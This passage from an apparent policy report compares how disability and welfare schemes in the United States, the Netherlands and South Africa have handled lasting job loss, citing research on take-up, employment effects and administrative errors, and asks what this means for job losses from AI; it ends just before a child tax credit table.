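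Americans can claim Social Security retirement benefits from age 62 if they accept a lower payment for life, and more of them seem to have done so in exposed areas. For an older worker, this is much simpler than applying for SSDI because it requires no medical evidence.

### Places that recovered and workers who did not

The 2013 study ended before the financial crisis and could describe only areas, not the people in them. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used payroll and census records to follow both from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the exposed areas gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in factories. But the new jobs were mostly in lower-paying industries such as retail, restaurants and hotels, and most went to young adults and immigrants taking their first American job.

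Few of the former factory workers left. People in exposed areas became less likely to take a job elsewhere, though many economists had expected the opposite. Because the population did not shrink and many older workers stayed out of work, the share of residents with a job fell even while the number of jobs grew.

The results for people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 are more mixed. In an area one standard deviation more exposed than average, the share of them with a job in 2010 was about 1 percentage point lower. By 2019, for every 100 workers, 2.5 more had a local job outside manufacturing, 1.2 fewer had a local factory job, and 1.6 fewer had a job in another area, a net loss of about a third of one job. Most of the gap had therefore closed by 2019, according to estimates by Autor and colleagues, although they call the fall in employment permanent.

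The loss of pay lasted longer. Autor and colleagues report that the original workers did not fully recover their earnings. Those who had started in well-paying manufacturing industries were working again by 2019, but more often in low-paying industries. Workers with low initial earnings did worst. They were less likely to have any job and much less likely to have moved up to a well-paid one.

When benefit rules depend on local conditions, people can lose aid because others in their county found work. Food aid waivers and the Medicaid exception both end when a county's unemployment rate falls far enough. A new restaurant that hires 20-year-olds lowers that rate, and a 58-year-old former machinist who can't get hired may then lose food aid or health coverage.

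#### Deaths

Some of the damage was to health. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026), in *Trading Goods for Lives*, studied the 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which exposed some areas to more competition from Mexico than others. In an area with average exposure, age-adjusted yearly deaths rose by 0.68 percent over the following 15 years (standard error 0.19). The increase was largest among working-age men, who had also lost the most jobs. Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026), in *The Silk Road of Ashes*, found that mortality among people aged 25 to 55 rose 2.1 percent in highly exposed areas compared with less exposed ones. They list more disability and less health insurance among the possible reasons.

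If job loss makes people ill, part of the growth in SSDI after a factory closes comes from people who became disabled because they lost their jobs. A stricter medical test that worked properly would not keep them off the rolls.

The effect on deaths seems to depend on the kind of job lost. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that mortality rises by about 1.5 percent when trade reduces the share of people with a job by one percentage point, but falls by about 0.5 percent when a recession causes the same reduction. The difference appears to come from manufacturing, since the Great Recession also raised mortality where it mainly eliminated factory jobs. Finkelstein and colleagues offer only speculative reasons for this. The results give some hope that losing office jobs would be less deadly, but recessions end, and a lasting loss of office work could have a different effect.

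### Why the rolls rose and then fell

Nationally, the number of disabled workers on SSDI rose from 5.3 million in 2001 to almost 9 million in 2014, then fell by about a fifth over the next ten years. Autor and Duggan predicted in 2003 that the share of adults on SSDI would rise by another 40 percent if nothing changed. The share did rise a great deal, but the later fall makes it unclear whether their explanation was right.

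Jeffrey Liebman (2015) put more weight on aging and on women's work. People in their late fifties are several times as likely to receive SSDI as people in their thirties, so the rolls grow when a large generation reaches that age. Between 1990 and 2010, people aged 50 to 64 grew from about 25 to 36 percent of adults aged 25 to 64. If 10 percent of this older group and 2 percent of those aged 25 to 49 were on SSDI (hypothetical but fairly realistic rates), the overall share would rise from 4.0 to 4.9 percent without any change in health, screening or jobs. More women had also worked long enough to be insured, which brought their claim rate closer to men's.

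This account fits the later decline well. Social Security moves disabled workers onto retirement benefits at full retirement age, which the oldest baby boomers reached in 2012 and millions more have reached since. But the decline also fits the other explanations. Unemployment fell steadily between 2014 and 2019, which should have reduced applications, and they did fall, from about 2.9 million in 2010 to 2.0 million in 2019. Judges also became stricter, approving about 60 percent of appeals in 2010 and about 45 percent in 2015.

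During the pandemic, applications for SSDI kept falling even though unemployment reached almost 15 percent in April 2020. Most people who lost jobs expected to go back to work and had generous unemployment benefits, and the Social Security Administration had closed its offices to most visitors. The research on office closings described earlier suggests that the closings alone would have kept many eligible people from applying.

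Aging probably explains a large part of the national trend in SSDI, but job loss can still explain why SSDI grew faster in places where imports grew faster. Aging could explain that difference only if those places were also aging faster. They were to some extent, since older factory workers stayed put, but the coal studies found that claims also followed the local economy, falling in the boom and rising in the bust.

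### How many recipients would otherwise have worked?

Critics of SSDI worry that it pays people who could support themselves. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) found a good way to test this. Some disability examiners are more lenient than others, and applicants can't choose their examiner. If two examiners receive similar applicants, any difference in later employment should be due to the benefit:

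effect of SSDI on employment = difference in share employed ÷ difference in share who receive SSDI

Suppose one examiner awards SSDI to 60 of 100 applicants and another awards it to 50 of 100. If 2.8 fewer people in the first group have jobs two years later, each additional award reduced the recipient's chance of having a job by an average of 2.8 ÷ 10, or 28 percentage points.

This estimate applies to the roughly 23 percent of applicants whose result depended on the examiner. The effect ranged from zero for the most severely impaired of these applicants to about 50 percentage points for the least impaired. So even among borderline cases, most would not have been working without the benefit. The study does not estimate the effect for the larger group whom every examiner would approve, but that effect is presumably small.

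These people applied for SSDI in 2005 and 2006, when unemployment was around 5 percent. They would probably have been less likely to find work in a town whose mine had closed, so SSDI would have kept fewer of them from working. But a person who spends ten years on SSDI because jobs were scarce in the first two years may no longer be employable when the jobs return.

### From one region to many occupations

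AI may do less local damage than the job losses in coal and factory regions did. When a factory closes in a small town, hundreds of people with similar skills look for work at once, and shops lose customers. If the same number of office jobs disappears across fifty cities, shops in each city lose few customers and most other employers carry on as before. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that the pace of change also matters. If demand for a skill declines slowly, some workers retire and young people choose other fields, so employers lay off fewer people.

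Job losses spread across the country would be worse in other ways. A laid-off furniture maker in North Carolina could in principle have moved to a city with more jobs, though few did, but moving wouldn't help a bookkeeper if demand for bookkeepers fell nationwide. The studies of import competition compare more exposed areas with less exposed ones, so they leave out anything that affects all areas equally and can't be used to estimate how much disability claims would rise if every region lost jobs together.

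SSDI's medical rules are also a poor fit for office workers. In 2003 the Supreme Court heard the case of Pauline Thomas, a former elevator operator with heart and back trouble, who argued that her old job had almost disappeared. The Court unanimously accepted the government's position that a person who can still do a previous job is not disabled, whether or not the job still exists. By the same rule, a bookkeeper with a bad back who can still keep accounts would not qualify, even if software had replaced nearly every bookkeeper. A claim based on depression or anxiety would have a better chance if the condition kept the person from doing the old job.

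The benefit formula could have the opposite effect. In one scenario from Dynan and colleagues, AI raises pay only for the top fifth of earners and nobody loses a job. Average wages would rise, and SSDI benefits for new recipients would rise with them, but most workers would earn the same as they would have without AI. SSDI would then replace a larger share of an ordinary wage, as it did in the years Autor and Duggan studied, and more people in poor health would have reason to apply.

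In the most severe of the four scenarios, the number of workers ends up 6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, or about 10 million fewer on current figures. If SSDI again gained one recipient for every ten jobs lost, the rolls would grow by about a million, to 8.2 million. That is fewer than in 2014, so the program could probably handle the increase. But the other nine in every ten people who lost jobs would need another source of income, and anyone out of work for more than five years would lose the right to claim SSDI if they later became ill.

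## The growth and reform of Dutch disability insurance

The share of insured workers in the Netherlands on disability benefits rose from 4 percent in the late 1960s to about 12 percent in the mid-1980s. People who lost their jobs in Britain and the United States also moved onto disability benefits, but the Dutch scheme was easier to enter and paid more. It later shrank faster than the British and American schemes, mainly after the government made employers responsible for workers who fell ill.

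### A route out of declining industries

The scheme began in 1967. It covered every employee, whatever had caused the illness or injury, and it paid for partial as well as full disability. Assessors compared a worker's old wage with the wage in jobs the worker could still do:

degree of disability = (old wage − wage in suitable jobs) ÷ old wage

Workers qualified for benefits after losing only 15 percent of their earning capacity. Someone who had earned €4,000 a month and could still do jobs paying €2,800 had lost 30 percent and received 21 percent of the old wage, or €840. At a loss of 80 percent or more, the benefit was 70 percent of the old wage, or €2,800 for the same worker (before 1985, the rate was 80 percent). Until 1987, officials could take poor job prospects into account, so many partly disabled workers received the full benefit.

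Koning and Lindeboom (2015) explain in *The Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment in the Netherlands* why this suited both workers and employers. Unemployment insurance also paid 70 percent of the old wage, but it ran out and required a job search. Disability benefits could last until age 65, and union contracts often raised them to 80 or 90 percent for the first few years.

Employers could avoid severance pay, usually one month's salary for each year of service, by moving workers onto disability benefits. Dismissing the €4,000 worker after 36 years cost €144,000, while the disability route cost the firm nothing extra because all employers shared the expense. Boards run jointly by employers' organizations and unions handled the claims, and neither side had much reason to refuse them. *Disability Insurance and Labor Market Exit Routes in the Netherlands* describes the scheme in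 the mid-1970s as the easiest way for employers to shed staff. It adds that workers found disability benefits more socially acceptable than unemployment benefits.

Researchers disagree about how many recipients were really unemployed. Aarts and de Jong used medical information from the 1980s and put the share at 33 to 51 percent. For 1993 to 2002, when the rules were already stricter, Koning and van Vuuren measured how new awards responded to wages and growth in each industry, and concluded that about a quarter of them were hidden unemployment.

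### Making employers pay

The government tried several approaches between 1993 and 2006.

| Reform | Change for the employer | Change for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1993: reassessments and benefit cuts | Little direct change, though many agreed to top up the lower benefits | Lower disability ratings and, for new claimants, benefits that depended on age and shrank over time |
| 1996: employer-paid sick leave | Pays the first year of sick pay, which a common fund used to cover | Gets sick pay from an employer with a reason to want an early return |
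| 1998: premiums tied to each employer's claims | Pays for the first five years of a former employee's benefit (ten years from 2006) | Same benefit, but probably more trouble getting hired with a known health problem |
| 2002: gatekeeper rules | Must assess the problem within six weeks and draw up a plan for a return to work within eight | Must cooperate, and cannot apply for benefits without a report on the plan |
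| 2004: longer sick leave | Pays for two years | Has to wait two years before applying |
| 2006: new scheme | Pays nothing toward benefits for full and permanent disability | Needs a wage loss of at least 35 percent |

Together these changes reversed the employer's incentives. If the worker earning €4,000 a month became fully but not permanently disabled after 2006, the firm could owe €67,200 in sick pay and as much as €336,000 in higher premiums over the next ten years. Many firms insure themselves against part of this cost.

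The 1998 premiums took years to have much effect because many employers didn't understand them until their own bills went up. Koning (2009) estimated that an unexpected premium increase reduced the number of a firm's workers going onto disability benefits by 15 percent.

The gatekeeper rules worked much faster. New awards fell from 1.4 percent of insured workers in 2001 to 0.8 percent in 2004, and Koning and Lindeboom cite an estimate that the rules and related measures reduced awards by about 40 percent. If an employer hasn't followed the procedure, the benefit agency can make the employer continue sick pay instead of accepting the claim. In a field experiment, officials screened applications more strictly in some regions than in others. About half of the resulting fall in claims came from people who decided not to apply, and half from people who went back to work during their sick leave.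 The experiment showed no increase in unemployment claims.

The 2006 scheme excluded workers who had lost 30 percent of their earning capacity. It also gave partly disabled workers a strong incentive to take a job. Someone who used to earn €4,000 and could still earn €2,000 gets 70 percent of the difference, or €1,400, for at most 38 months. After that, the worker keeps this benefit only by earning more than €1,000, half of what they could still earn. Otherwise it drops to the level of social assistance, the Dutch minimum income benefit. For partly disabled workers, the benefit eventually becomes something like an in-work credit and pays least to those who can't find an employer.

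By 2012, new awards had fallen to about 0.5 percent of insured workers a year, and the share on benefits to 7.2 percent, from 11 percent in 2001. But many of the people who would once have received benefits did not have jobs. Between 2002 and 2010, the share of men in poor health who received any benefit fell from 46.9 to 38.1 percent, while the share with a job rose only from 55.8 to 57.2 percent. Some of the men counted as jobless may have worked a little, since the survey counted only jobs of more than 12 hours a week. Still, Koning and Lindeboom find that more men in poor health had neither work nor benefits.

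Disability benefits for temporary workers came from collective funds, so a firm could avoid the risk of paying for disability benefits by hiring temporary workers instead of permanent staff. Workers without permanent contracts received 42 percent of new awards in 2007 and 55 percent in 2011. The rise was too large to be explained by the growth of temporary work alone, though this doesn't prove that employers were deliberately putting people in poor health on temporary contracts. The government later decided to charge employers for these workers' benefits too.

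Even so, an employer can adapt a job or offer lighter duties only if it still has work for the employee. A company that replaces its bookkeeping department with software has no bookkeeping job for a sick bookkeeper to return to. The Dutch reforms are good evidence that employers who need workers can prevent many disability claims, but they don't show what happens when employers don't need workers.

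### What replaced the lost benefits

In 1993, the Netherlands began reassessing people who were already on disability benefits under stricter rules. Before then, assessors had to find five occupations a person could still do, each with at least ten workers in the region, and could not count occupations far below the person's level of education. The new rules required only three occupations, made the region about three times as large and dropped the education limit. Assessors used the average wage of the best-paid occupations they found, so finding more occupations could lower the disability rating but never raise it. An occupation counted even if it had no vacancies.

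The government reassessed the youngest recipients first. It had not yet reached the older ones in November 1996, when parliament voted to keep the old, more generous rules for people who were 45 or older on August 1, 1993. Two people born a month apart could therefore face different rules.

Borghans, Gielen and Luttmer (2014), in *Social Support Substitution and the Earnings Rebound*, compared about 84,000 recipients within two and a half years of that cutoff. On average they had been on disability benefits for more than ten years. In 1999, about two years after the reassessments, those just under the age limit received €1,076 a year less in disability benefits than those just over it. They earned €624 more and received €305 more from other programs. After adjusting for personal characteristics, the researchers calculated

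share replaced by earnings = extra earnings ÷ lost disability benefits = 0.62

share replaced by other programs = extra benefits ÷ lost disability benefits = 0.30

About two-thirds of the money from other programs was unemployment insurance. As people used up those benefits, the share from other programs fell to 0.14 by 2005. The share from earnings was 0.71 that year, not significantly different from 0.62. Even people rated fully disabled replaced about half of their lost benefits by earning more.

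These are averages for a small cut of about 10 percent, and the stricter rules lowered the ratings of only about 13 percent of the group. Some people did much worse. The share of people whose income was less than half their former earnings was 1.6 percentage points higher just under the age limit than just over it.

The 62 cents depended on employers' willingness to hire. The Dutch economy was booming in the late 1990s, which Borghans and colleagues say may have raised the figure. It held up in the recession of the early 2000s, but by then many of these people already had jobs, and keeping a job in a mild recession is usually easier than finding one. The researchers also could not measure how many of the new jobs would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

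If nobody had hired the people who lost disability benefits, and other programs had covered the same share, a person who lost €1,000 would have received €300 from those programs at first and €140 several years later. More people would probably have claimed other benefits if they couldn't find work, though a partner's wages or some savings can disqualify a person from social assistance. Britain's stricter reassessments of 2010 to 2013, in a weaker labor market, did not significantly increase employment.

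### Too few doctors

Most claims under the 2006 scheme (WIA) need an assessment by a specialist insurance doctor, and UWV, the agency that runs the scheme, has too few of them. The backlog of new claims grew from about 14,000 at the end of 2024 to 25,000 in September 2025, according to *Structuur van de uitvoering werk en inkomen (SUWI)* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment. Applications had risen faster than expected, partly because of mental illness. UWV also stopped using freelance doctors in October 2025 because the arrangement might count as disguised employment, and by December only 23 of those doctors had joined its staff.

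More than 11,000 applicants had been waiting over six months by the end of March 2026, up from about 6,000 in September. In *Structuur van de uitvoering werk en inkomen (SUWI)* (2026), the ministry forecasts a backlog of 100,000 to 150,000 claims by 2030. UWV can pay applicants an advance while they wait, but they don't know whether they will qualify. The agency had aimed to end waits of more than six months by the end of 2026, but UWV (2026) now calls that target uncertain.

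Fewer people appear to be on WIA benefits than planned. In the parliamentary questions *De Wet werk en inkomen naar arbeidsvermogen (WIA)-cijfers*, Patijn (2026) asks the minister to confirm that there were about 480,000 benefits in 2025, compared with roughly 570,000 expected when the scheme began. So a government can keep the cost of disability insurance within its forecasts and still be unable to process new claims on time.

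UWV has coped partly by examining people less thoroughly. It gives most applicants over 60 a simplified assessment that usually ends in a full benefit, even for some who would otherwise have received a partial benefit or none. It now reassesses existing recipients only in cases of serious medical or financial hardship, so others whose health has changed may wait a long time for the right payment. For years, applicants who sent UWV a formal notice that its decision was late moved ahead of those who hadn't, but the ministry has ended that practice.

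Many decisions have also been wrong. Benefits depend on a worker's past daily wage, which UWV calculated incorrectly in 12.5 percent of cases from 2020 to 2024. That error rate fell to 3.0 percent in 2025, but 8.3 percent of all WIA decisions were still incorrect in the last quarter of that year. UWV is rechecking 51,000 files for wage errors and planned to start compensating underpaid people in October 2026.

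All this has happened without a large loss of jobs. Universal Credit absorbed a surge of claims in 2020 because staff relaxed their checks and software calculated payments from wage data, but neither measure can easily replace a medical examination. After mass layoffs, the two years of sick leave would delay some disability claims, but perhaps not for long enough to train more doctors, which takes about four years in this specialty.

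Lower wages could increase claims even if nobody's health got worse. A worker who used to earn €4,000 and can now only do jobs that pay €2,800 has a 30 percent loss. If those jobs paid €2,500, the loss would be 37.5 percent, and the worker would qualify. The minimum wage limits this effect.

The government wants nurses and other trained staff to take over some of the doctors' tasks. It has also proposed abolishing the separate benefit for full and permanent disability, which pays 75 percent of the old wage. Doctors have to predict whether a condition will last before this benefit can be awarded, and they often can't. Of the people rated fully but only temporarily disabled between 2006 and 2010, just 14 percent had left that category by the time of a 2013 study, some because they had reached retirement age or moved to the permanent benefit. Abolishing the permanent benefit would shorten assessments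 but could reduce payments to future claimants with the most serious conditions.

Unions saw such proposals as part of a plan to save money. The cabinet had intended to cut social security by €6.5 billion and lower the maximum wage used to calculate benefits by 20 percent (Blacquière, *Kabinet en vakbonden in de clinch over sociale zekerheid*, 2026). On September 29, 2026, the cabinet withdrew the planned cuts to disability and unemployment benefits (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet*, 2026), and the unions suspended their strikes. Talks with unions and employers continued in November, when the minister, Hans Vijlbrief, said he wanted to discuss reform, not money (Dagblad010, *Minister Vijlbrief verwacht 'snelle resultaten' rond de WIA*, 2026).

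Another proposal would shorten employer-paid sick leave to one year. This would reduce the cost of hiring someone with a health problem. But it would give employers less reason to help people return to work, and UWV would probably have to examine many people who now recover in the second year of leave. Welingelichte Kringen's *WIA-instroom zorg +33%, onderwijs +43%* (2026) reports that since 2022, new WIA awards have risen by 33 percent in health care, 43 percent in education and 52 percent in public administration.

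## South Africa's grants under lasting mass unemployment

Many jobless adults in South Africa have never earned a wage, unlike the people supported by the British, American and Dutch disability schemes. The official unemployment rate was 33.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). It was 44.0 percent on a broader measure that mainly adds people who are available for work but have given up looking. Only about 40 percent of working-age people have a job. The official rate has been above 20 percent for more than two decades, through periods of growth and recession, so South Africa is the closest existing example of a means-tested system in a country where much of the population has no wages.

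### Grants for people not expected to work

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) pays about 26 million grants a month. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, puts this year's cost at just under R290 billion. Grants cost 3.6 percent of national income in 2025/26, up from 2.8 percent in 2006/07, and cover about 40 percent of the population. The amounts below come from Kelly's *Everything you need to know about social grants*.

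| Grant | Monthly amount | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Child support | R580 | Children in low-income families |
| Older persons | Up to R2,400 (R2,420 from age 75) | People aged 60 or over with limited means |
| Disability | Up to R2,400 | Adults under 60 who are unable to work, with limited means |
| Social Relief of Distress | R370 | Adults under 60 with almost no income |

The last of these began only in 2020. Before that, the government paid children, older people and disabled people on the assumption that other adults could support themselves by working. About 12 million adults had no regular income and no grant of their own. The country has contributory unemployment insurance, but it pays nothing to someone who has never been hired. The World Bank's *South Africa Social Assistance Programs and Systems Review* notes that the insurance covers only people who work in the formal sector.

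### One pension, several adults

Jobless adults survived largely by living with someone who received a grant. Damons reports that about 73 percent of people over 60 receive the older persons grant and many use it to feed an extended family.

Suppose a grandmother lives with two jobless adult children and two grandchildren. Her pension and the two child grants bring in R3,560 a month, or R712 per person. The food poverty line, the official estimate of what a person needs to buy enough food, was R796 in 2024. The table shows how the household's income changes if both adults also get the R370 grant, and when the grandmother dies.

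| Monthly income per person | Without the R370 grants | With two R370 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother alive, five people | R712 | R860 |
| After her death, four people | R290 | R475 |

The family's main protection against unemployment ends when one person dies, and that person need not have lost a job or looked for one.

Sharing also affects where people live. Stephan Klasen and Ingrid Woolard found that unemployed South Africans put off setting up their own households and stayed with, or moved back to, relatives who had a wage or a pension. Many of those relatives lived in rural areas with few jobs, so living with them for support could make it harder to find work.

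Economists disagree about whether the pension discourages work. Bertrand, Mullainathan and Miller (2003) found in a 1993 household survey that working-age adults who lived with a pensioner worked considerably less than similar adults who did not. But the study counted only people who lived in the home. If a grandmother's pension pays her daughter's bus fare to Johannesburg and the daughter finds a job there, the comparison leaves her out, and adults in pension households appear less likely to work. When Posel, Fairburn and Lund (2006) added absent migrants to the same data, the negative effect disappeared, and women in pension households were more likely to have left for work.

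Ardington, Case and Hosegood (2009) followed households in rural KwaZulu-Natal and found that employment rose after someone began to draw a pension, mainly because other members left to work elsewhere. The pension paid their costs until they found a job, and a grandmother could look after the children. The study is stronger evidence than a single survey because it compares the same households before and after. However, Vimal Ranchhod (2009) found that when a household lost its pensioner, more of the remaining middle-aged and older members went to work. So the pension probably helps some people look for jobs in the cities and allows others to do without poorly paid work at home.

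### The Social Relief of Distress grant

President Cyril Ramaphosa announced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in April 2020 as a six-month payment to people who had lost their livelihoods in the COVID-19 lockdown. It began at R350 a month and rose to R370 in 2024. That buys about as much as $47 in the United States.

The High Court judgment on the grant, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes the rules. An applicant must be between 18 and 59 and have an income of no more than R624 a month. SASSA accepts applications only online. It checks each applicant against government databases of taxpayers, students with state aid and people with unemployment insurance, and asks the banks how much money came into the applicant's account. It repeats these checks every month.

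The grant has no taper, so a person who earns R600 has R970 with the grant, while a person who earns R650 gets no grant and has R650. Anyone who earns more than R624 but less than R970 would be better off earning R600.

#### A R200 gift

For example, a woman might make R500 a month selling vegetables to customers who pay into her bank account. The grant brings her total to R870. If her brother transfers R200 one month for her son's school shoes, the bank reports R700, which is over the limit, and SASSA refuses that month's grant. She then has R700 for the month, R170 less than if her brother had sent nothing.

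If he had given her the money in cash, it would not have shown up in the bank check. But to keep the grant, she would have had to leave it off the application form, which requires her to report all money received in the past month, including gifts. Her neighbor, who lives with a grandmother whose pension pays for their daily food, can easily pass the bank check.

She can appeal online within 90 days, but the regulations do not allow evidence that she left out of her application, so a letter from her brother would make no difference. If he sends nothing the following month, she qualifies again.

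The National Treasury argued in court that no other method proves as reliably what people live on, and that ignoring gifts and loans would add up to R60 billion a year to the cost. That would pay another 13.5 million people R370 a month, so the estimate looks extreme. But the Treasury is right that some people live comfortably on regular money from relatives, and officials can't tell them apart from the vegetable seller by looking at a bank record.

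### Who gets wrongly refused

Errors began in the first weeks. *20 years of SASSA* (Damons, 2026) recounts that SASSA had 6.3 million complete applications by late May 2020 but had paid only 116,867 people by the end of the month. SASSA rejected 2.1 million people because they appeared in the unemployment insurance database, and later said that up to 85 percent of those rejections might have been wrong. The database was out of date and listed people who had lost their jobs as employed.

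In April 2022 the government made everyone reapply, introduced the monthly bank test for all applicants and set the income limit at R350. It wanted to stay within a budget for 10.5 million people. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, almost 5 million fewer than the budget could cover. After a lawsuit the government raised the limit to R624, and by October it was paying about 7.5 million people a month. It has not changed the limit since, although the food poverty line has risen.

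The government has estimated that 18.3 million people have incomes low enough to qualify. About 8 million receive the grant, and a survey by Howson, Baduza and colleagues, in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, gives some idea why the others don't. They interviewed 900 poor people who had gone without the grant in at least one of three months, and on average 76 percent met the rules each month. The survey included only people below a poverty line that is well above R624, so the share among all rejected applicants could be lower. People without a phone, a bank account or identity documents were among those most at risk of exclusion. This is the administrative burden that Herd and Moynihan describe, though here it comes from software rather than queues at an office.

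Campaigners told the appeal court that the databases are wrong in 33 percent of cases and that applicants lose 99 percent of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The high rate of failed appeals could mean that most of the original decisions were right. One would also expect most appeals to fail when applicants can't submit new evidence, since the tribunal sees the same data that produced the refusal.

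Checks catch fraud. In 2024 two computer science students at Stellenbosch University found that people were applying for grants in the names of teenagers who had just turned 18. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) responded by asking applicants it found suspicious to prove their identity with a face scan or fingerprints, and some genuine recipients then waited months for their money.

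### The court case

South Africa's constitution gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance, and requires the state to widen access step by step "within its available resources". Both sides in the case relied on this provision. The research group Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign #PayTheGrants supported their challenge with affidavits from 79 applicants.

On January 23, 2025, Judge Leonard Twala found several of the regulations unconstitutional. He agreed with the government that public spending needs safeguards, but held that these must not exclude people entitled to the grant. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, to stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, and to raise both the grant and the income limit over time. He also rejected the argument that the grant was only temporary. The government had moved the grant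 into the same law as the other grants, and almost a third of the labor force was unemployed.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. Damons reports that the judges asked repeatedly why people too poor to own a phone could not get help at a SASSA office. The state's lawyer replied that the system has about 15 million people in it and that processing them by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that old data could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal. The court had not ruled by late November, and the old rules still apply.

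The finance minister has extended the grant to March 2028. GroundUp's *SRD grant extended for another year, minister announces* (2026) reports that he also cut this year's allocation from R36.9 billion to R35.6 billion because fewer people than expected had received the grant. With 8.6 million people unemployed, low take-up is at least as likely to be caused by the checks as by a lack of need.

### Should it become a basic income?

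The Department of Social Development has drafted a permanent Basic Income Support policy. The cabinet sent back a first version in November 2024 and asked for closer links to employment. The department says the new version is ready, but the Treasury has insisted that it wait for the court ruling on the SRD grant. The department still hopes for cabinet approval by the end of March 2027, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

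Supporters point to the scale of poverty. Statistics South Africa put about 23 million people, 38 percent of the population, below its lower-bound poverty line in 2023. The current grant is less than half the food poverty line. It has risen by under 6 percent since 2020, much less than prices, while the older persons grant has kept pace with inflation since 2006. The campaigners' lawyer told the appeal court that they want gradual increases, and that the R20 increase in 2024 cost only about R2 billion, less than 1 percent of spending on grants. He accused the Treasury of presenting the highest possible costs without that context.

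Some campaigners also argue that the grants would generate enough extra tax revenue to cover part of their cost. amandla.mobi's *Unlocking true prosperity UBI report* (2026) cites research which found that social protection spending stimulates the economy more than other government spending, especially in unequal countries, because poor people spend most of what they get. That is a reason to prefer grants to other spending, but it doesn't show that the extra tax revenue would cover their cost, and raising taxes to fund them would reduce the stimulus.

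The Treasury told the courts that it would like to reach more people but can't afford to. It estimated that the changes the campaigners want would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rise. Even at the current grant amount, costs could double to about R74 billion if many more people qualified. Paying R796, the 2024 food poverty line, to all 18.3 million eligible people would cost about R175 billion, five times the present budget.

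The money would have to come from a small group of taxpayers. South Africa has 16.8 million people in work, many of them on low wages, and a few million people pay most of the income tax. In 2024/25 the government already expected to spend R321.6 billion more than it collected, and interest on its debt was rising. Tax increases are also hard to get through parliament. In 2025 the government dropped a half-percentage-point rise in value-added tax, which would have raised roughly R13 to R14 billion a year, after parties in its own coalition opposed it. The campaigners would rather tax wealth and high incomes. The Treasury believes that further tax increases would hurt growth, and that growth and jobs are the only lasting way to reduce poverty.

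Both arguments have merit. A tight budget is a good reason to keep the grant low or expand it slowly, but a poor reason to keep a database that wrongly rejects people, because the state then saves money by denying grants to those who happen to have outdated records.

#### Effects on jobs

Opponents also worry that paying unemployed adults discourages them from working. In *Cash transfers and labour supply under structural unemployment*, Köhler, Stanwix and Bhorat (2026) tested this by comparing people who gained or lost the grant at different times, using a survey that interviewed the same people several times in 2021 and 2022. They summarize the results in Econ3x3's *Promises and limits* (2026).

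| Average change, in percentage points | After gaining the grant | After losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Share who look for work | +3.4 | −7.1 |
| Share with a job | +2.2 | Almost −3 |

The R370 grant probably helps people find work by paying for transport, phone data and printed CVs. Employment fell among people who lost the grant, and this result is hard to dismiss because anyone who lost it because they had found work would make the fall look smaller.

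The gain in employment was 2.6 percentage points in the first three months but had disappeared by the third quarter. About two-thirds of unemployed people were already looking for work, so the shortage of vacancies soon limited what more searching could achieve. Other jobless adults in the same household searched less when someone received the grant and more when that person lost it. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of other applicants, through the competition for jobs that Landais and colleagues describe, but the study could not measure this.

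The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier analysis of the grant's first year, in Polity's *Special Covid-19 grants not only provided income relief* (2023), found a larger temporary rise in employment, of up to 8.6 points, and no reliable effect on job search. Two 2026 papers by Lateef Bello and Dorah Dubihlela concluded that the grant reduced household income and food security. Econ3x3's *Flawed methods lead to dangerous conclusions on SRD lifeline* (2026) seems right to reply that they misread how the grant works: SASSA pays it to people because they are poor, so recipients would have lower incomes even if it helped them.

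So the evidence gives little support to the fear that a grant this small keeps people out of work. A payment two or three times as large could have a different effect, and nobody has tested one on this scale in South Africa. The cabinet wants to tie the grant to job programs, but training and job search can help only as many people as employers will hire.

### Differences from rich countries

South Africa's income per person is less than a tenth of that of the United States at market exchange rates, so the low level of the SRD grant is weak evidence of what a rich country could pay. If AI raised output while replacing workers, a government would have more to tax than South Africa does, provided it could tax profits as well as wages.

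Rich countries also have better records of what people earn. More than a quarter of employed South Africans work outside the formal sector, for employers who may never report their pay, so the state relies on bank deposits. With payroll data like Britain's, it could have seen that the money from the vegetable seller's brother was not wages. But payroll data would be less useful if more people moved from regular jobs to selling goods or services on their own. South Africans have found even self-employment difficult to enter, and only about 15 percent of workers are self-employed, compared with at least 30 percent in a typical middle-income country.

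Mass unemployment in South Africa began before the child support grant was introduced in 1998, and long before the SRD grant, so neither grant can have caused it. This also means the grants can't show how a benefit system copes in the first years after people lose good wages. South African families had decades to adapt by forming households around whoever had an income. An American bookkeeper with a mortgage and parents in another state would have to adjust much faster, and from a much higher standard of living.

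## Payments without an earnings condition: the 2021 US child credit, the Alaska dividend and cash trials

South Africa checks every month that people on its Social Relief of Distress grant still have almost no income. A few American programs have paid cash without checking income monthly or requiring recipients to earn. In 2021 Congress gave the full child tax credit to families with no earnings. Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, and charities and local governments have run more than a hundred trials of regular cash payments. The main worry about such payments is that some people will stop working.

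### The child tax credit in 2021

Before 2021 the US child tax credit was worth up to $2,000 per child, but its earnings phase-in kept about a third of children from getting the full amount, according to Columbia University's poverty center in *Children Left Behind by the Child Tax Credit in 2022*. For 2021 only, the American Rescue Plan Act removed the phase-in and raised the credit to $3,600 per child under 6 and $3,000 per child aged 6 to 17. The IRS paid half the credit in monthly installments from July to December and the rest after families filed tax returns in 2022.

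The table shows the credit for a single parent with two children under 6, using 2021 tax rates.

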